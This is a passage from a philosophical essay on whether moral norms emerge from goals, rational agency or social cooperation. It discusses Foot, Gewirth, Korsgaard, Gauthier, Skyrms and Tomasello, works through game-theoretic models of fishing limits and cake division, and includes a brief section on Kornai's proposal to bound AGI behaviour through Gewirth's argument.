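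This still doesn't settle what wrongness is. One reductionist could identify it with the villagers' disapproval, and another with the suffering they disapprove of. A non-naturalist could reject both proposals and accept every detail of the village's history. Weak emergence is a claim about how a moral practice arises and is compatible with all four accounts of moral facts.

The general claim that norms emerge from interaction predicts very little, because it is true both of a village that becomes gentle and of one that takes up cockfighting. To get a prediction, a theorist has to specify who the agents are, what they want, what they can see of one another's behaviour and how they respond, and then work through the consequences. There may be no quicker way to find out what will happen, so it is risky to call any outcome inevitable in advance. Some writers have proposed numerical measures of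 emergence, but measuring how far a whole differs from its parts would not show whether its norms were kind. A detailed model can turn out to be wrong. If it predicts that villagers will develop a norm against cruelty and real people in the same conditions do not, the theorist has made a mistake and can look for it.

Strong emergence excludes reduction by definition, because conditions 3 and 4 require a new kind of property that does not reduce to its basis. It also predicts less. Under condition 6, we could know all the natural facts about an alien species, including its goals, intelligence and social life, and still be unable to tell whether any moral facts held for it. The emergentist would need bridge laws, which are harder to find in ethics than in the study of the mind. Someone who thinks that consciousness strongly emerges from the brain can at least compare brain states with the experiences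 people report, but nobody has a way of detecting wrongness that does not already rely on moral judgement.

A strong emergentist who believed that morality emerges from goals would need a law that whenever a system has a goal, there is something it morally ought to do. No study of thermostats or bacteria could confirm such a law. Its defenders would have to argue for it from premises about value, reasons or rational agency.

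## Whether goals and reasoning lead to moral obligations

A goal sets a standard of success. A thermostat that lets the pipes freeze has failed, and a burglar who breaks into a house with nothing to steal has made a mistake. He ought to have watched the house for longer. In this sense there are facts about what any goal-directed system ought to do, as the thesis from goals requires. But this "ought" is not moral, since by the same standard the burglar does well when he finds a house full of silver. The thesis also requires that some facts about what a system ought to do are moral, and the existence of a goal does not establish that.

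### Foot on morality and etiquette

Immanuel Kant called advice of this kind a hypothetical imperative, because it tells people what to do given something they want. Philippa Foot, in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), gives the example of a traveller whom we advise to take a certain train because we believe he is going home. If we learn that the train doesn't stop there, or that he is going somewhere else, we take the advice back. But someone who tells a man that he ought not to cheat his neighbour will not take it back on learning that he enjoys cheating and expects to profit. Kant held that moral judgements like this one are categorical imperatives, which apply to people whatever they want.

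Foot accepted that we use moral language in this way, but she pointed out that we talk about etiquette in the same way. By the etiquette of her day, an invitation written in the third person should be answered in the third person, even by someone who thought the rule was nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room does not decide he was mistaken when he hears that the member is resigning tomorrow. Yet hardly anyone thinks that a rule of etiquette gives everyone a reason to obey it. A follower of Kant therefore has to show that morality does give everyone such a reason, and Foot could find no good argument for this.

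Some philosophers had argued that a person who ignores morality contradicts himself. Foot answered that he does so only if he has accepted the rules he breaks, and that a man can consistently rob people while hoping that nobody robs him. She wrote that such a man "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". He need not be irrational either, because people act irrationally when they defeat their own purposes, and villainy may serve his. She suspected that moral duties feel inescapable because of strict moral teaching. A person can feel that he has to do something when nothing compels him, just as he can feel as if he is falling without believing that he is moving.

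Foot thought people could be moral without being secretly selfish. Someone can want to relieve another person's suffering simply for that person's sake, and someone who loves truth and liberty has a lasting reason to be just. She recalled the citizens of Leningrad, who held out through a terrible siege even though only their devotion to the city protected them from the Germans, and they might have lost that devotion.

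On this account, a moral rule applies to everyone but gives a reason to act only to those who care about what it protects or have some other interest in keeping it. *Mrs. Foot on the Sufficiency of Hypothetical Imperatives* (Beck, 1971), a reply to an earlier version of the argument, described one of Foot's proposed systems as workable in practice if people shared the relevant desires. The people of Leningrad did share them. But a system can have goals without sharing those desires, so Foot's account gives no reason to expect moral obligations in every goal-directed system.

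Foot later changed her mind. The forum discussion *Furthering Philippa Foot* quotes her explanation that she had assumed reasons must rest on the agent's desires, a view philosophers associate with Hume. Her later work grounded reasons in what human beings need to live well as the kind of creature they are. The central question in most of the arguments that follow is whether reasons depend on desires. Someone who denies that they do can say that the villain has a reason to stop regardless of what he wants, but then has to explain where that reason comes from.

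Other philosophers build a moral theory on Hume's assumption. Clarke (2019), in *Reconsidering the Nature of Moral Reality*, defends Richard Carrier's Goal Theory, an openly egoist theory in which all reasons depend on desire. Clarke concludes that if any moral system is true, it is probably this one. But because reasons depend on desire, the theory gives all agents the same obligations only if their relevant desires agree.

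### Gewirth's argument from action to rights

Alan Gewirth, an American philosopher, tried to do without shared desires. In *Reason and Morality* (1978) he argued that anyone who acts at all has to accept a moral principle, because every action depends on the same general conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out the reasoning from the agent's own point of view. Slightly rearranged, it runs:

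1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good, at least in the sense that it is worth pursuing.
3. Freedom and well-being are necessary for my purposes, whatever those purposes are.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must hold that other people ought not to interfere with them, which amounts to claiming a right to them.
6. My being an agent with purposes is a sufficient reason for this claim.
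7. So I must accept that every purposive agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

The word "good" in the second step has no moral meaning. A burglar's break-in counts as good in this sense because he thinks it worth his while. Freedom here means controlling one's behaviour by one's own unforced choice, so coercion and deception both reduce it. Well-being covers basic needs such as life, health and food, protection from losses such as theft or a broken promise, and things that help people to achieve more, such as education and income. Mountaineers and tomato growers need very different skills, but both need freedom and well-being to succeed.

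Gewirth called his conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of the people their actions affect, as well as their own. It also requires them to help people who cannot secure these goods for themselves, provided that helping does not require a comparable sacrifice. If Gewirth is right, a burglar who ties up a householder is inconsistent as well as cruel, because he claims freedom for himself as an agent and denies it to another agent.

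Hume's point that no "ought" follows from plain facts does not immediately defeat Gewirth's argument, because it starts from value judgements that agents themselves make. But this starting point limits what he can prove. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that he shows at most that every rational agent must believe all agents have rights, not that they actually have them. It argues that this makes no practical difference, since nobody could have a better reason to follow a principle than being logically required to accept it. The difference does matter to whether moral facts arise from agency, because a belief can be unavoidable and still be false. For example, people who are deciding what to do must treat their options as open, even if the laws of physics have already fixed the outcome.

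### From needing something to having a right to it

Most of the problems have come from the fifth step. If two soldiers from opposing armies meet in a wood, each wants the other not to shoot, because each has to stay alive to achieve anything. But neither has to think that the other would be doing wrong by shooting.

Bernard Williams objected to this step in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). According to Beyleveld (2013), in *Williams' False Dilemma*, Williams accepted that if being an agent is enough to give one person a right, it gives everyone else the same right, but he denied that an agent has to claim a right at all. He argued that one person's reasons for acting are not in themselves reasons for anyone else to act. If wanting something were enough to require claiming a right to it, people would also have to claim a right to succeed in each of their particular projects.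 Someone who claims no right to her freedom has not agreed that others may take it away, because she can refuse to make any rule on the matter and simply want them to leave her alone.

That last point is a good answer to Gewirth, who thought that an agent who claimed no right would have to regard the loss of her freedom as acceptable. The soldier doesn't believe that his enemy has a duty to spare him, but he still doesn't find his own death acceptable.

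Deryck Beyleveld, who has spent his career defending Gewirth, agrees that Williams refuted an argument but denies that it was Gewirth's. *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?* explains that Williams starts from what an agent wants, whereas Gewirth starts from what an agent must accept to understand herself as one. To act is to do one thing in order to bring about another, so an agent must accept that if something is necessary for her purpose, she ought either to do it or to give up the purpose. Freedom and well-being are necessary whatever her purposes are. She must therefore accept that she ought to defend them, unless she is willing to let her ability to act suffer. Beyleveld includes this exception because he does not assume that everyone wants to go on being an agent.

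Agnes cannot defend her freedom if another agent, Brian, takes it away. Beyleveld infers that she must also hold that Brian ought not to take it, and so must claim a right to it. If she said that she has this right because she is cleverer than Brian, she would have to admit that she would lose it if she became less clever. But she would still be an agent, and every agent has to claim the right. So being an agent must be enough to have the right, which means that Brian has it too. The same reasoning answers Williams's worry about particular projects. Agnes could abandon any of them and still be an agent, so she does not have to claim a right to its success.

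This is a good reply to Agnes's boast about her intelligence, but only if she already had to claim a right against Brian. Each soldier can accept that he ought to defend his own life and that the other ought to defend his, but it does not seem to follow that either ought to hold his fire. Beyleveld answers that an attacker makes it impossible for his victim to defend herself, as she ought to. He considers the objection that an earthquake could do the same, and that we would then stop saying she ought to defend herself. Perhaps the attacker can stop saying it too. Beyleveld thinks not, because the attacker wills the attack. The attacker would be treating his own will as the authority over her person, when he has to accept that the authority is hers. But Williams could say that the attacker has to accept only that she will claim this authority and is rational to do so. I need not obey every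 claim that someone else is rational to make, and Beyleveld does not seem to have shown why this one is different.

Beyleveld (1991) checked all the published criticisms of Gewirth against his own reconstruction of the argument and blamed the resistance on misunderstanding. He has also argued, more cautiously, that even if the move from one agent's rights to everyone's rights fails, anyone who already believes that all agents deserve equal concern and respect must accept Gewirth's principle. This conclusion is much easier to believe, but it assumes the impartiality that Gewirth hoped to derive from agency alone.

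Gewirth's full argument runs to some 380 pages, so a gap could easily go unnoticed. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, rebuilt the main steps in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. They used David Kaplan's logic for words such as "I" and "here" to represent what an agent must accept from her own point of view. In this logic, a sentence is valid if it is true whenever anyone utters it. They combined it with a logic of obligation that can handle the duties people acquire by breaking other duties. After minor repairs, the argument was valid, which means only that the conclusion follows from the premises and definitions they gave the program. A critic who rejects the move from need to right can still reject the premise or definition that allows it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that they do not aim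 to defend Gewirth's theory.

### Kornai's proposal for artificial agents

In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, András Kornai (2014) proposed using Gewirth's argument to keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) from harming people, which is why he wanted a computer-checked proof of it. An AGI would act for purposes and reason about consequences, so it would meet Gewirth's starting conditions. If the argument is sound, any AGI able to understand it would have to accept that other agents have rights to freedom and well-being, whatever its own goals were. Kornai thought that, for such machines, the argument would override the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

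Kornai compared this limit to the limits of mathematics. No machine can square the circle with ruler and compass, whatever it believes about circles. A moral proof is different because it can affect conduct only through belief. A machine that rejects Gewirth's principle can still kill people, and the proof could show at most that it contradicts itself by doing so. Kornai admitted that the pain of self-contradiction is "relatively mild" and that we see agents living with contradictions all the time. He hoped that more competent machines would restrain less competent ones, as people restrain one another, but acknowledged that this has often failed among humans.

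Kornai himself raised other difficulties. An AGI might not recognise human beings as agents, and so might have no more qualms about harming them than most people have about poisoning termites. A loose coalition of machines might deny that it has a single "I", which the argument needs as its starting point. Gewirth also wrote as if agents had unlimited time to think, whereas many moral conflicts arise because people have to act before they can work out the consequences. The proof may also not be reliable enough. Kornai set a safety limit of one error in 10<sup>64</sup> logical operations, but he estimated that reasoning in published mathematics and physics goes wrong at least once in a million papers.

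Kornai's follow-up, *Safety without alignment* (2023), repeats that the principle binds any human or AGI if Gewirth's argument is correct. In slides from a 2025 talk, *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*, Kornai suggested that it would not be hard to turn language models into agents that set their own goals. Such an agent would declare itself an agent and so submit to Gewirth's principle. If Gewirth's argument is sound, this declaration logically commits the machine to the principle, but the argument doesn't make the machine follow it.

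*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) links belief to conduct by definition, treating ethical conduct as part of what makes behaviour a free action. One requirement is that an agent must be able to believe rationally that its reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. A thief generally fails this test because he steals to keep what he takes, and he could not expect to keep it if everyone with his reasons stole. By this definition, every truly autonomous machine is ethical. A cunning machine that robs people would not count as truly autonomous, but the definition would not stop it from robbing them.

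### Korsgaard and the shmagent

Christine Korsgaard also argues that agency commits people to morality, but she starts from reflection rather than from needs. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she observes that a person can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. To answer, they need a principle, which they find in their conception of who they are, perhaps a mother, a doctor or a citizen. They could give up any of these roles, but they would still be a creature that needs some such conception in order to have reasons at all. Korsgaard calls this their humanity, and concludes that anyone who values anything on reflection must value their own humanity. She then argues that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are, so anyone who values their own humanity must also value everyone else's.

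In later work Korsgaard compared actions with houses. A house that lets in the rain is bad by a standard set by what houses are for, not one imposed from outside. In her view, acting is a way of making oneself into a unified agent instead of a jumble of impulses. An action that fails to do this is defective, and she argues that only people who follow the moral law can fully unify themselves.

Korsgaard's step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing other people's resembles the step Williams attacked in Gewirth. The soldier in the wood can value his own power of reflection, fully understand why his enemy wants to live, and still shoot. Korsgaard would say he cannot really understand the enemy's reasons without feeling some of their force. That may be true of most people, but it sounds more like a fact about human sympathy than a condition of acting at all.

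David Enoch argued in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) against all attempts to derive obligations from the aims that agency requires. Even if nobody counts as an agent without certain aims, a sceptic can reply that he is content to be a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks those aims. Enoch compared this to chess. Someone who pushes the pieces around to make pretty patterns isn't really playing chess, because she isn't aiming at checkmate, but telling her this won't make her try for checkmate. She would first need a reason to play chess, just as the sceptic would first need a reason to be an agent.

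The main reply, developed by Luca Ferrero and others, is that nobody can leave agency the way people leave a game. Deciding to stop being an agent and asking for a reason to be one are both things an agent does. Enoch answered that being unable to stop being an agent is not a reason to be one. If a tyrant forced someone to play chess for life, she might still have no reason to care about checkmate.

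Beyleveld thinks that Enoch's objection does not apply to Gewirth's argument, which concerns what someone must accept to understand what an agent is. People can be agents even if they misunderstand what an agent is. Beyleveld adds that a person who asks why she should care about this understanding is assuming that reasons depend on desires, and that she has attitudes that move her to act, which only an agent has.

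These replies work for a thin kind of agency, since anyone who asks for reasons has purposes and chooses means to them. But thin agency seems to bring only hypothetical imperatives with it, which was Foot's conclusion. If agency also requires valuing other people's humanity, morality does follow, but it is then hard to believe that agency is inescapable. A dictator who spends thirty years outwitting his rivals makes plans, sticks to them and revises them when they fail, all without valuing his rivals' humanity. Korsgaard can call his agency defective, but it is unclear what the defect has prevented him from doing.

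### Ayala's argument from intellect

Ayala argues about what intelligent creatures will come to do, not what consistency demands of them. He holds that a moral capacity is unavoidable in a creature with foresight, evaluation and choice, because it will eventually judge its own actions. He also thinks that this capacity appears only above a threshold of intelligence, much as water warms gradually but boils only at a certain temperature.

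Gewirth's agent has roughly the same three abilities as Ayala's, since she chooses freely, judges her purpose to be good and works out what it requires. Yet Gewirth thinks these abilities commit her to a definite principle, while Ayala leaves the moral code largely to culture. Both could be right, because a society may live by a code that a fully consistent reasoner would reject. But Ayala's argument then gives little support to the thesis from reasoning, which predicts that sapient systems will come to accept the same moral claims. Two intelligent species could both have his three abilities, yet one might forbid the killing of weak infants and the other might require it.

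The abilities to foresee consequences, compare options and choose between them are probably also not enough for any kind of moral judgement. A castaway alone on an island might burn half her driftwood now and save the rest for winter. She foresees the cold, judges one plan better than another and chooses it. But she is judging what is prudent, much as a chess player judges which move will help win the game. To make a moral judgement, she would need a further standard, and the three abilities do not determine what that standard is.

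Ayala could reply that the castaway would make moral judgments if someone else washed ashore. But even if humans inevitably have this capacity, it does not follow that they will inevitably use it. Humans were presumably able to learn to read long before anyone invented writing. Foresight, evaluation and choice may likewise have given our ancestors a capacity for morality, but that would not explain why they developed a moral practice.

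### Morality as harmony with a larger system

Some writers have tried to derive morality from goals by placing every agent in a hierarchy. A person consists of organs and cells, and belongs to a family, a society and an ecosystem. Each level has its own goals or tendencies. On this view, a person is healthy when the goals of her parts fit with hers, and moral when her goals fit with those of the larger system she belongs to. A cancer cell that multiplies at the body's expense would therefore be acting immorally.

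The view has some appeal. Lying, theft and violence tend to damage groups, and a biologist can investigate whether a part helps or harms the whole without first settling any moral question. The view also applies to creatures of any kind, as it must if morality emerges from goals.

But a perfectly obedient worker ant is fully moral by the standard of harmony. It gathers food, looks after larvae that are not its own and dies defending the nest, and it has no goal that competes with the colony's. By this standard it is more moral than any human being, since even devoted citizens have some wishes that conflict with what their society needs. Yet it has never judged anything right or wrong. If a defender replies that morality does not require judgement, then "morality" means only cooperative behaviour, and the theory no longer explains either moral practice or moral facts.

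The loyal servant of a vicious regime is a worse problem for the theory, because he understands what he is doing. He might be a railway official who draws up timetables for trains that carry prisoners to their deaths. He works late, believes in the regime's aims and wants nothing for himself. A colleague deliberately loses files so that some of the prisoners can escape. The official's goals fit those of the system and his colleague's do not, so under the theory the official is moral and the colleague is immoral. I think this is as clear a sign as any that the theory is wrong.

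A defender could reply that the official is in conflict with a larger system than the state, because the regime is at war with much of humanity. But the defender then has to explain why humanity is the right level to choose. An ecosystem might do better with far fewer people in it, and by that standard letting a plague spread could be more moral than stopping it. Some versions of the view appeal to a still higher level, a supposed tendency of all life to find and release energy in ever more elaborate ways, but a murderous regime can be very good at releasing energy.

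Alternatively, harmony could be mutual, so that a system must also serve its members. This condemns the regime if its victims count as members. The regime's leaders have decided that the victims do not, and overruling them requires a standard for who ought to count, which the idea of harmony does not provide. It also does not determine who should give way when goals conflict. A government can reform itself until its goals match those of its citizens, or indoctrinate their children until the citizens' goals match its own, and the two outcomes may be equally harmonious.

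A defender could add that members must be able to accept the arrangement freely, knowing what it requires of them and what they get in return. That would rule out both the regime and the indoctrination. It would also bring the view close to David Gauthier's argument that self-interested agents have reason to agree to moral constraints. In his argument, the terms of the agreement set the standard, and harmony is at most a result of keeping to them.

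## How moral norms can arise among agents who need one another

Two families fish the same lake. Each can keep to an agreed limit or take extra fish at night, and neither finds out what the other did until the season ends. If both keep to the limit, the fish stay plentiful and both families do well. But whatever one family does, the other catches more by breaking the limit. If they care only about their own catch, both will break it and end up worse off than if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The thesis that morality emerges from social life does not require the families to like each other, so its defenders have to explain how two selfish families could come to keep the limit.

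The table gives each family's payoff for a season, with the Olsens' first.

| | Bergs keep the limit | Bergs break it |
|---|---|---|
| Olsens keep the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Olsens break it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

### Repeated dealings

Neither family has a reason to hold back in a single season, but they may have one over many seasons, because each can respond to what the other did. Suppose each family keeps the limit until the other breaks it, then breaks it every year afterwards. Whether this threat works depends on how much the families care about the future. Their discount factor, δ, is the value of a payoff next year as a fraction of the same payoff now. It can also stand for the chance that there will be another season.

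Keeping the limit for ever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Breaking it brings 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the limit is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the limit is worth 30 and breaking it is worth 14. At 0.3, breaking it is worth more, about 5.4 compared with 4.3. The limit also holds only if the families don't know which season will be the last. If they did, both would break the limit in that season, so neither would lose anything by breaking it in the season before, and so on back to the first.

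Permanent retaliation is a harsh policy, since one mistake ruins the lake for good. The political scientist Robert Axelrod recommended a milder one called tit-for-tat, which had done well in his computer tournaments. A player who uses it cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod thought that soldiers in the trenches of the First World War had done something similar, because opposing sides often avoided shooting to kill unless the other side had caused casualties. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, doubt that the soldiers were in a prisoner's dilemma, because the men at the front had nothing to gain by shooting first.

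Still, the repeated game is probably closer to early human life than a game played only once. Our ancestors lived in small bands, so they would almost never have dealt with anyone just once, as Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999) point out in *Models and Reality*.

However, the same threat can support many other arrangements. Suppose the Olsens break the limit every second year while the Bergs always keep it, and both families understand that any other breach will end the arrangement. The Olsens average 4 a year and the Bergs 1.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, the Bergs' future is worth at least 14.2 if they accept this and at most 14 if they break the limit themselves, so they are better off accepting it.

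Under the folk theorem, a general result in game theory, almost any pair of average payoffs that the game allows can be stable if the players are patient enough and each gets more than the 1 a year they could secure without cooperation. Breaking the limit every year is also stable, however patient the families are, because neither can gain by being the only one to stop. A group can even keep a useless practice such as duelling alive by shunning anyone who refuses a duel. Repeated dealings can therefore explain why a norm lasts, but not why a group has that norm rather than another, and an arrangement's stability is no evidence that it is fair.

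### Gauthier's case for being trustworthy

When two travellers swap closed bags and will never meet again, either can hand over an empty bag instead of the promised goods without fear of retaliation. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier argued that even here a self-interested person can have good reason to be honest. He defended the traditional idea of morality as a rational and impartial constraint on the pursuit of one's own interest. He thought this constraint can be rational because people who each pursue their own interest directly often end up with a worse result for everyone.

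Gauthier asked what kind of person does best for herself. A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for herself at the time. A constrained maximiser keeps a fair agreement if she expects the other person to keep it too, but cheats anyone she expects to cheat her. She benefits because other constrained maximisers will deal honestly with her. People must be able to judge one another's characters for this to work, but their judgment need not be perfect.

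Suppose that cheating an honest partner is worth 1, an honest swap 2/3, a swap of empty bags 1/3, and giving up the goods for an empty bag 0. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and swap honestly, and q the chance that one of them trusts a cheat who has seen what she is like. The average payoffs are then:

- for a constrained maximiser, 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3
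- for a straightforward maximiser, 1/3 + 2rq/3

Everyone starts from the 1/3 that a swap of empty bags would bring. The constrained maximiser gains another 1/3 when she meets and recognises someone like herself, and loses 1/3 when a cheat takes her in. The straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 whenever he takes in an honest person. Comparing the two lines shows that it pays to be a constrained maximiser when

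p/q > (r + 1)/r.

If half the population is honest, honesty does better than cheating only when honest people recognise each other more than three times as often as cheats fool them. Suppose honest people recognise each other nine times out of ten. If cheats fool them one time in five, the average payoff is 0.45 for honesty and 0.40 for cheating. If cheats fool them two times in five, the payoffs are about 0.42 for honesty and 0.47 for cheating.

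The condition is harder to meet when honest people are scarce. If they make up a tenth of the population, p must be more than eleven times q, while in a population that is almost entirely honest, p only has to be a little more than twice q. So Gauthier's argument explains how honesty could last in a society better than how it could begin. Cheats also have a reason to practise looking honest, which raises q.

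Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning applies only to a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The formula does treat r as a fixed fact about other people. But if everyone chooses a character at the same time, each person needs to know what the rest will choose. If they all expect the others to be straightforward maximisers, nobody gains by choosing differently.

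A reason to be a certain kind of person is also not always a reason to act like one. McClennen, in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, states Gauthier's conclusion as the claim that, under certain conditions, it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of maximising one's own utility. But once the other traveller has let go of his bag, a self-interested person has nothing more to gain by being honest. Gauthier held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. That principle seems too strong. A man might profit from always being disposed to carry out his threats, because people would give in to him. But if he threatens to sink the boat he is sitting in and someone defies him, it doesn't follow that sinking it would be rational.

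### Danielson's moral robots

The Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson tried to settle the matter with a tournament of computer programs. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), he sides with Gauthier and reports that his moral programs did better than amoral competitors in games such as the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. In Chicken, each player wants the other to give way, but both do worst if neither does. The programs could communicate, test one another's principles and copy those that worked. This makes Gauthier's idea more definite, because one program can examine another's principle in a way that no person can examine a stranger's character.

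Four kinds of player were important in Danielson's discussion of the prisoner's dilemma. An unconditional cooperator always cooperates and an unconditional defector never does. A conditional cooperator cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it. A reciprocal cooperator is more selective, and cooperates only when it has to do so in order to get the other's cooperation. The payoffs from the lake show how these principles compare. Suppose each player meets one player of every kind, including its own, for a single round:

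| Player | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 6 |
| Unconditional defector | 8 |
| Conditional cooperator | 10 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 12 |

Both players that adjust to their partner beat the defector, as Gauthier would expect. But the reciprocal cooperator comes first only because it gains 5 by exploiting the unconditional cooperator, which gets nothing. Most people would not call someone moral who dealt honestly with everyone except the trusting. A defender of reciprocal cooperation could say that unconditional cooperators do harm because they allow defectors to survive. That may be a reason for unconditional cooperators to be more careful, but it is a poor justification for exploiting them.

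Danielson's robots also needed special conditions. An encyclopedia article likewise titled *Artificial Morality* notes that in his early work he expected ethics to produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, which is impossible according to game theory. The programs managed it because each could make its move depend on the other's principle, which people usually have to guess.

### Skyrms's cake

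Brian Skyrms, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, started with an easier problem and expected less of his agents. His *Evolution of the Social Contract* imagines two people dividing a chocolate cake to which neither has any special claim. Each writes down the share they demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for. Otherwise a referee eats the cake.

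Reason and self-interest do not determine how much of the cake each player should demand. If Jack is sure that Jill will demand a tenth, he does best to demand nine-tenths, and if Jill is sure that he will demand nine-tenths, she does best to demand a tenth. Every way of dividing the whole cake is stable in this sense. Yet *Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms, 1999) reports that people split the cake equally when they play the game in experiments. Skyrms wanted to know where this habit could have come from.

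In his simplest model there are three strategies, which are to demand a third, a half or two-thirds. Players from a very large population meet at random, and strategies that do well spread, either because successful players have more offspring or because others imitate them. Game theorists call the rule for this spread the replicator dynamics:

next share = current share × (average payoff of the strategy / average payoff in the population).

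If a tenth of the population demands half and that strategy earns 20 per cent more than the average, 12 per cent will demand half in the next round.

Once everyone demands half, nobody can do better by changing, because someone who demands two-thirds gets nothing and someone who demands a third gets only a third. But a population can also get stuck with half the players greedy, demanding two-thirds, and the other half modest, demanding a third. Modest players always get their third. Greedy players get two-thirds when they meet a modest player, which happens half the time, so they also average a third. A newcomer who demands half succeeds only against modest players and averages a quarter. The newcomer's strategy dies out, even though everyone would be better off if they all adopted it.

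Alexander and Skyrms measured how often this happens in a version with ten dimes instead of a cake. They started from 100,000 randomly chosen populations. In 62,209 of them, everyone ended up demanding five dimes. Another 27,469 ended in a mixture of players demanding four and players demanding six, and 8,801 in a mixture of threes and sevens. The remaining 1,521 ended even further from equality. With larger or smaller coins, between 57 and 63 per cent of the starting populations reached equal division. These shares of starting points would equal the probability of fairness evolving only if every starting point were equally likely, and nobody knows how our ancestors started out.

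Occasional experiments or mistakes can eventually move a population out of an unequal mixture. H. Peyton Young proved that if they are rare enough, the population will spend nearly all its time at equal division in the very long run. But the wait may be very long, because for a population of 10,000 to leave the mixture of fours and sixes, 1,334 of the players who demand six would have to try demanding five at the same time. Alexander and Skyrms admit that this explanation is "less than compelling".

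Skyrms got a much stronger result by dropping the assumption that players meet at random. In his model, a player whose strategy is used by a share p of the population meets another player using that strategy with probability p + e(1 − p), where e measures the correlation. When e is 0, players meet at random, and when it is 1, they meet only their own kind. D'Arms and his colleagues report that once e reached 0.2, nearly every population that began with all three strategies ended in equal division.

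Correlation hurts greedy players because they get nothing when they meet one another. When e is 0.2, the mixture of greedy and modest players settles at only three-eighths greedy. A newcomer who demands half meets another of her kind a fifth of the time and a modest player half the time. She averages 0.35 of a cake, slightly more than the third that everyone else gets, so her strategy spreads.

### Who meets whom

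D'Arms and colleagues asked why players with the same strategy should meet more often than chance. If genes influence how much people demand, relatives will tend to make similar demands, and they often deal with each other. But Skyrms offered no evidence that genes do influence this, and he wanted an explanation that would also cover learning and culture. Children may learn a strategy from their parents and then play with others who learned the same one, which would produce some correlation. Adults who think about their own advantage are less likely to match the players around them, because in a population of modest players they would do better by becoming greedy.

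D'Arms and his co-authors therefore asked which players would want to meet their own kind. Players who demand half would, since they get half from one another and nothing from the greedy. Modest players have no reason to care, because they get their third from anybody, and greedy players have good reason to avoid each other. When the simulation gave a correlation of 0.2 only to those who demand half, many starting populations again ended up as a mixture of greedy and modest players. Greedy players no longer met one another more often than chance, so they went back to being half of the mixture. A newcomer who demands half then averages 0.3 of a cake, less than the third that the others get.

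When greedy players also avoided one another to the same degree, about 67 per cent more starting points led to the mixture than before. Adding a penalty for being choosy, because players who turn down partners may end up with none, raised the number by roughly another 13 per cent.

Barrett and colleagues agree that people often choose whom they deal with, and expect the same result when they do. They also point out that Skyrms allowed only fixed demands. If everyone tosses a coin before each meeting and demands a third on heads and two-thirds on tails, players average a third, and a newcomer who always demands half averages only a quarter. This population has no separate classes of greedy and modest people, but it wastes as much as one that does and resists the fair strategy just as well.

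Alexander and Skyrms replaced the correlation with a less arbitrary arrangement, a 100 by 100 grid of 10,000 players. Each player played with its eight neighbours, then copied the most successful one if that neighbour had done better. Equal division took over in more than 99.5 per cent of the runs, after about 16 generations on average. In the exceptions, fewer than 17 of the 10,000 players had demanded half at the start. To find out whether the grid or the copying rule was responsible, they gave each player eight new random partners in every generation. Equal division then took over in only about 68 or 70 per cent of runs, depending on the copying rule, compared with more than 99 per cent under either rule when neighbours were fixed.

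The grid helps because fair players form patches. Those just behind the edge of a patch have only fair neighbours and earn 5 from each of the eight, for a total of 40. A player just outside the patch who demands 6 can earn at most 30, because at least three of his neighbours belong to the patch and he gets nothing from them. So the fair players have no reason to copy him, while the players outside the patch begin to copy the fair ones.

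*Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice* replies directly to D'Arms and his co-authors, in part with a spatial model. The model is a good reply to the complaint that the correlation was put in by hand, because on the grid it arises from where people live. But greedy players on the grid can't move away from one another or look for modest partners, as they could in the simulations that favoured the unequal mixture. Whether fairness spreads seems to depend on how freely people can choose their partners, and on whether modest people can refuse greedy ones. In the cake game a modest player has no reason to refuse, because she never asks for more than a third. A real person who knew that someone else would offer her half might well leave.

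D'Arms and his co-authors suggest that the referee in the cake-division game could represent food that spoils while people argue over it, or a fight that would do more harm than the food would do good. Even so, as Wagner notes, simple bargaining models leave out how people get or create the thing they divide. This omission matters a good deal because many people would object to equal shares if one person had done most of the work or needed the cake more.

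### Tomasello on working together

In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that moral norms arose from working together. He divides the evolution of morality into two steps. In the first, early humans came to depend on hunting and gathering in pairs or small parties. Someone who could not find a partner went hungry, and people avoided partners who took all the food. Each person therefore had reason to care how his partner was doing and what his partner thought of him.

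Tomasello argues that partners also began to think of themselves as a "we". If one person drives an antelope towards a trap where another is waiting, both know what each role requires, whoever fills it. Since they could swap roles, neither has a special claim to the meat. By agreeing to hunt together they make a joint commitment, and if one of them wanders off, the other protests and the deserter accepts that the protest is fair. This is the main difference from the fishing families, who respond to a breach by making it unprofitable.

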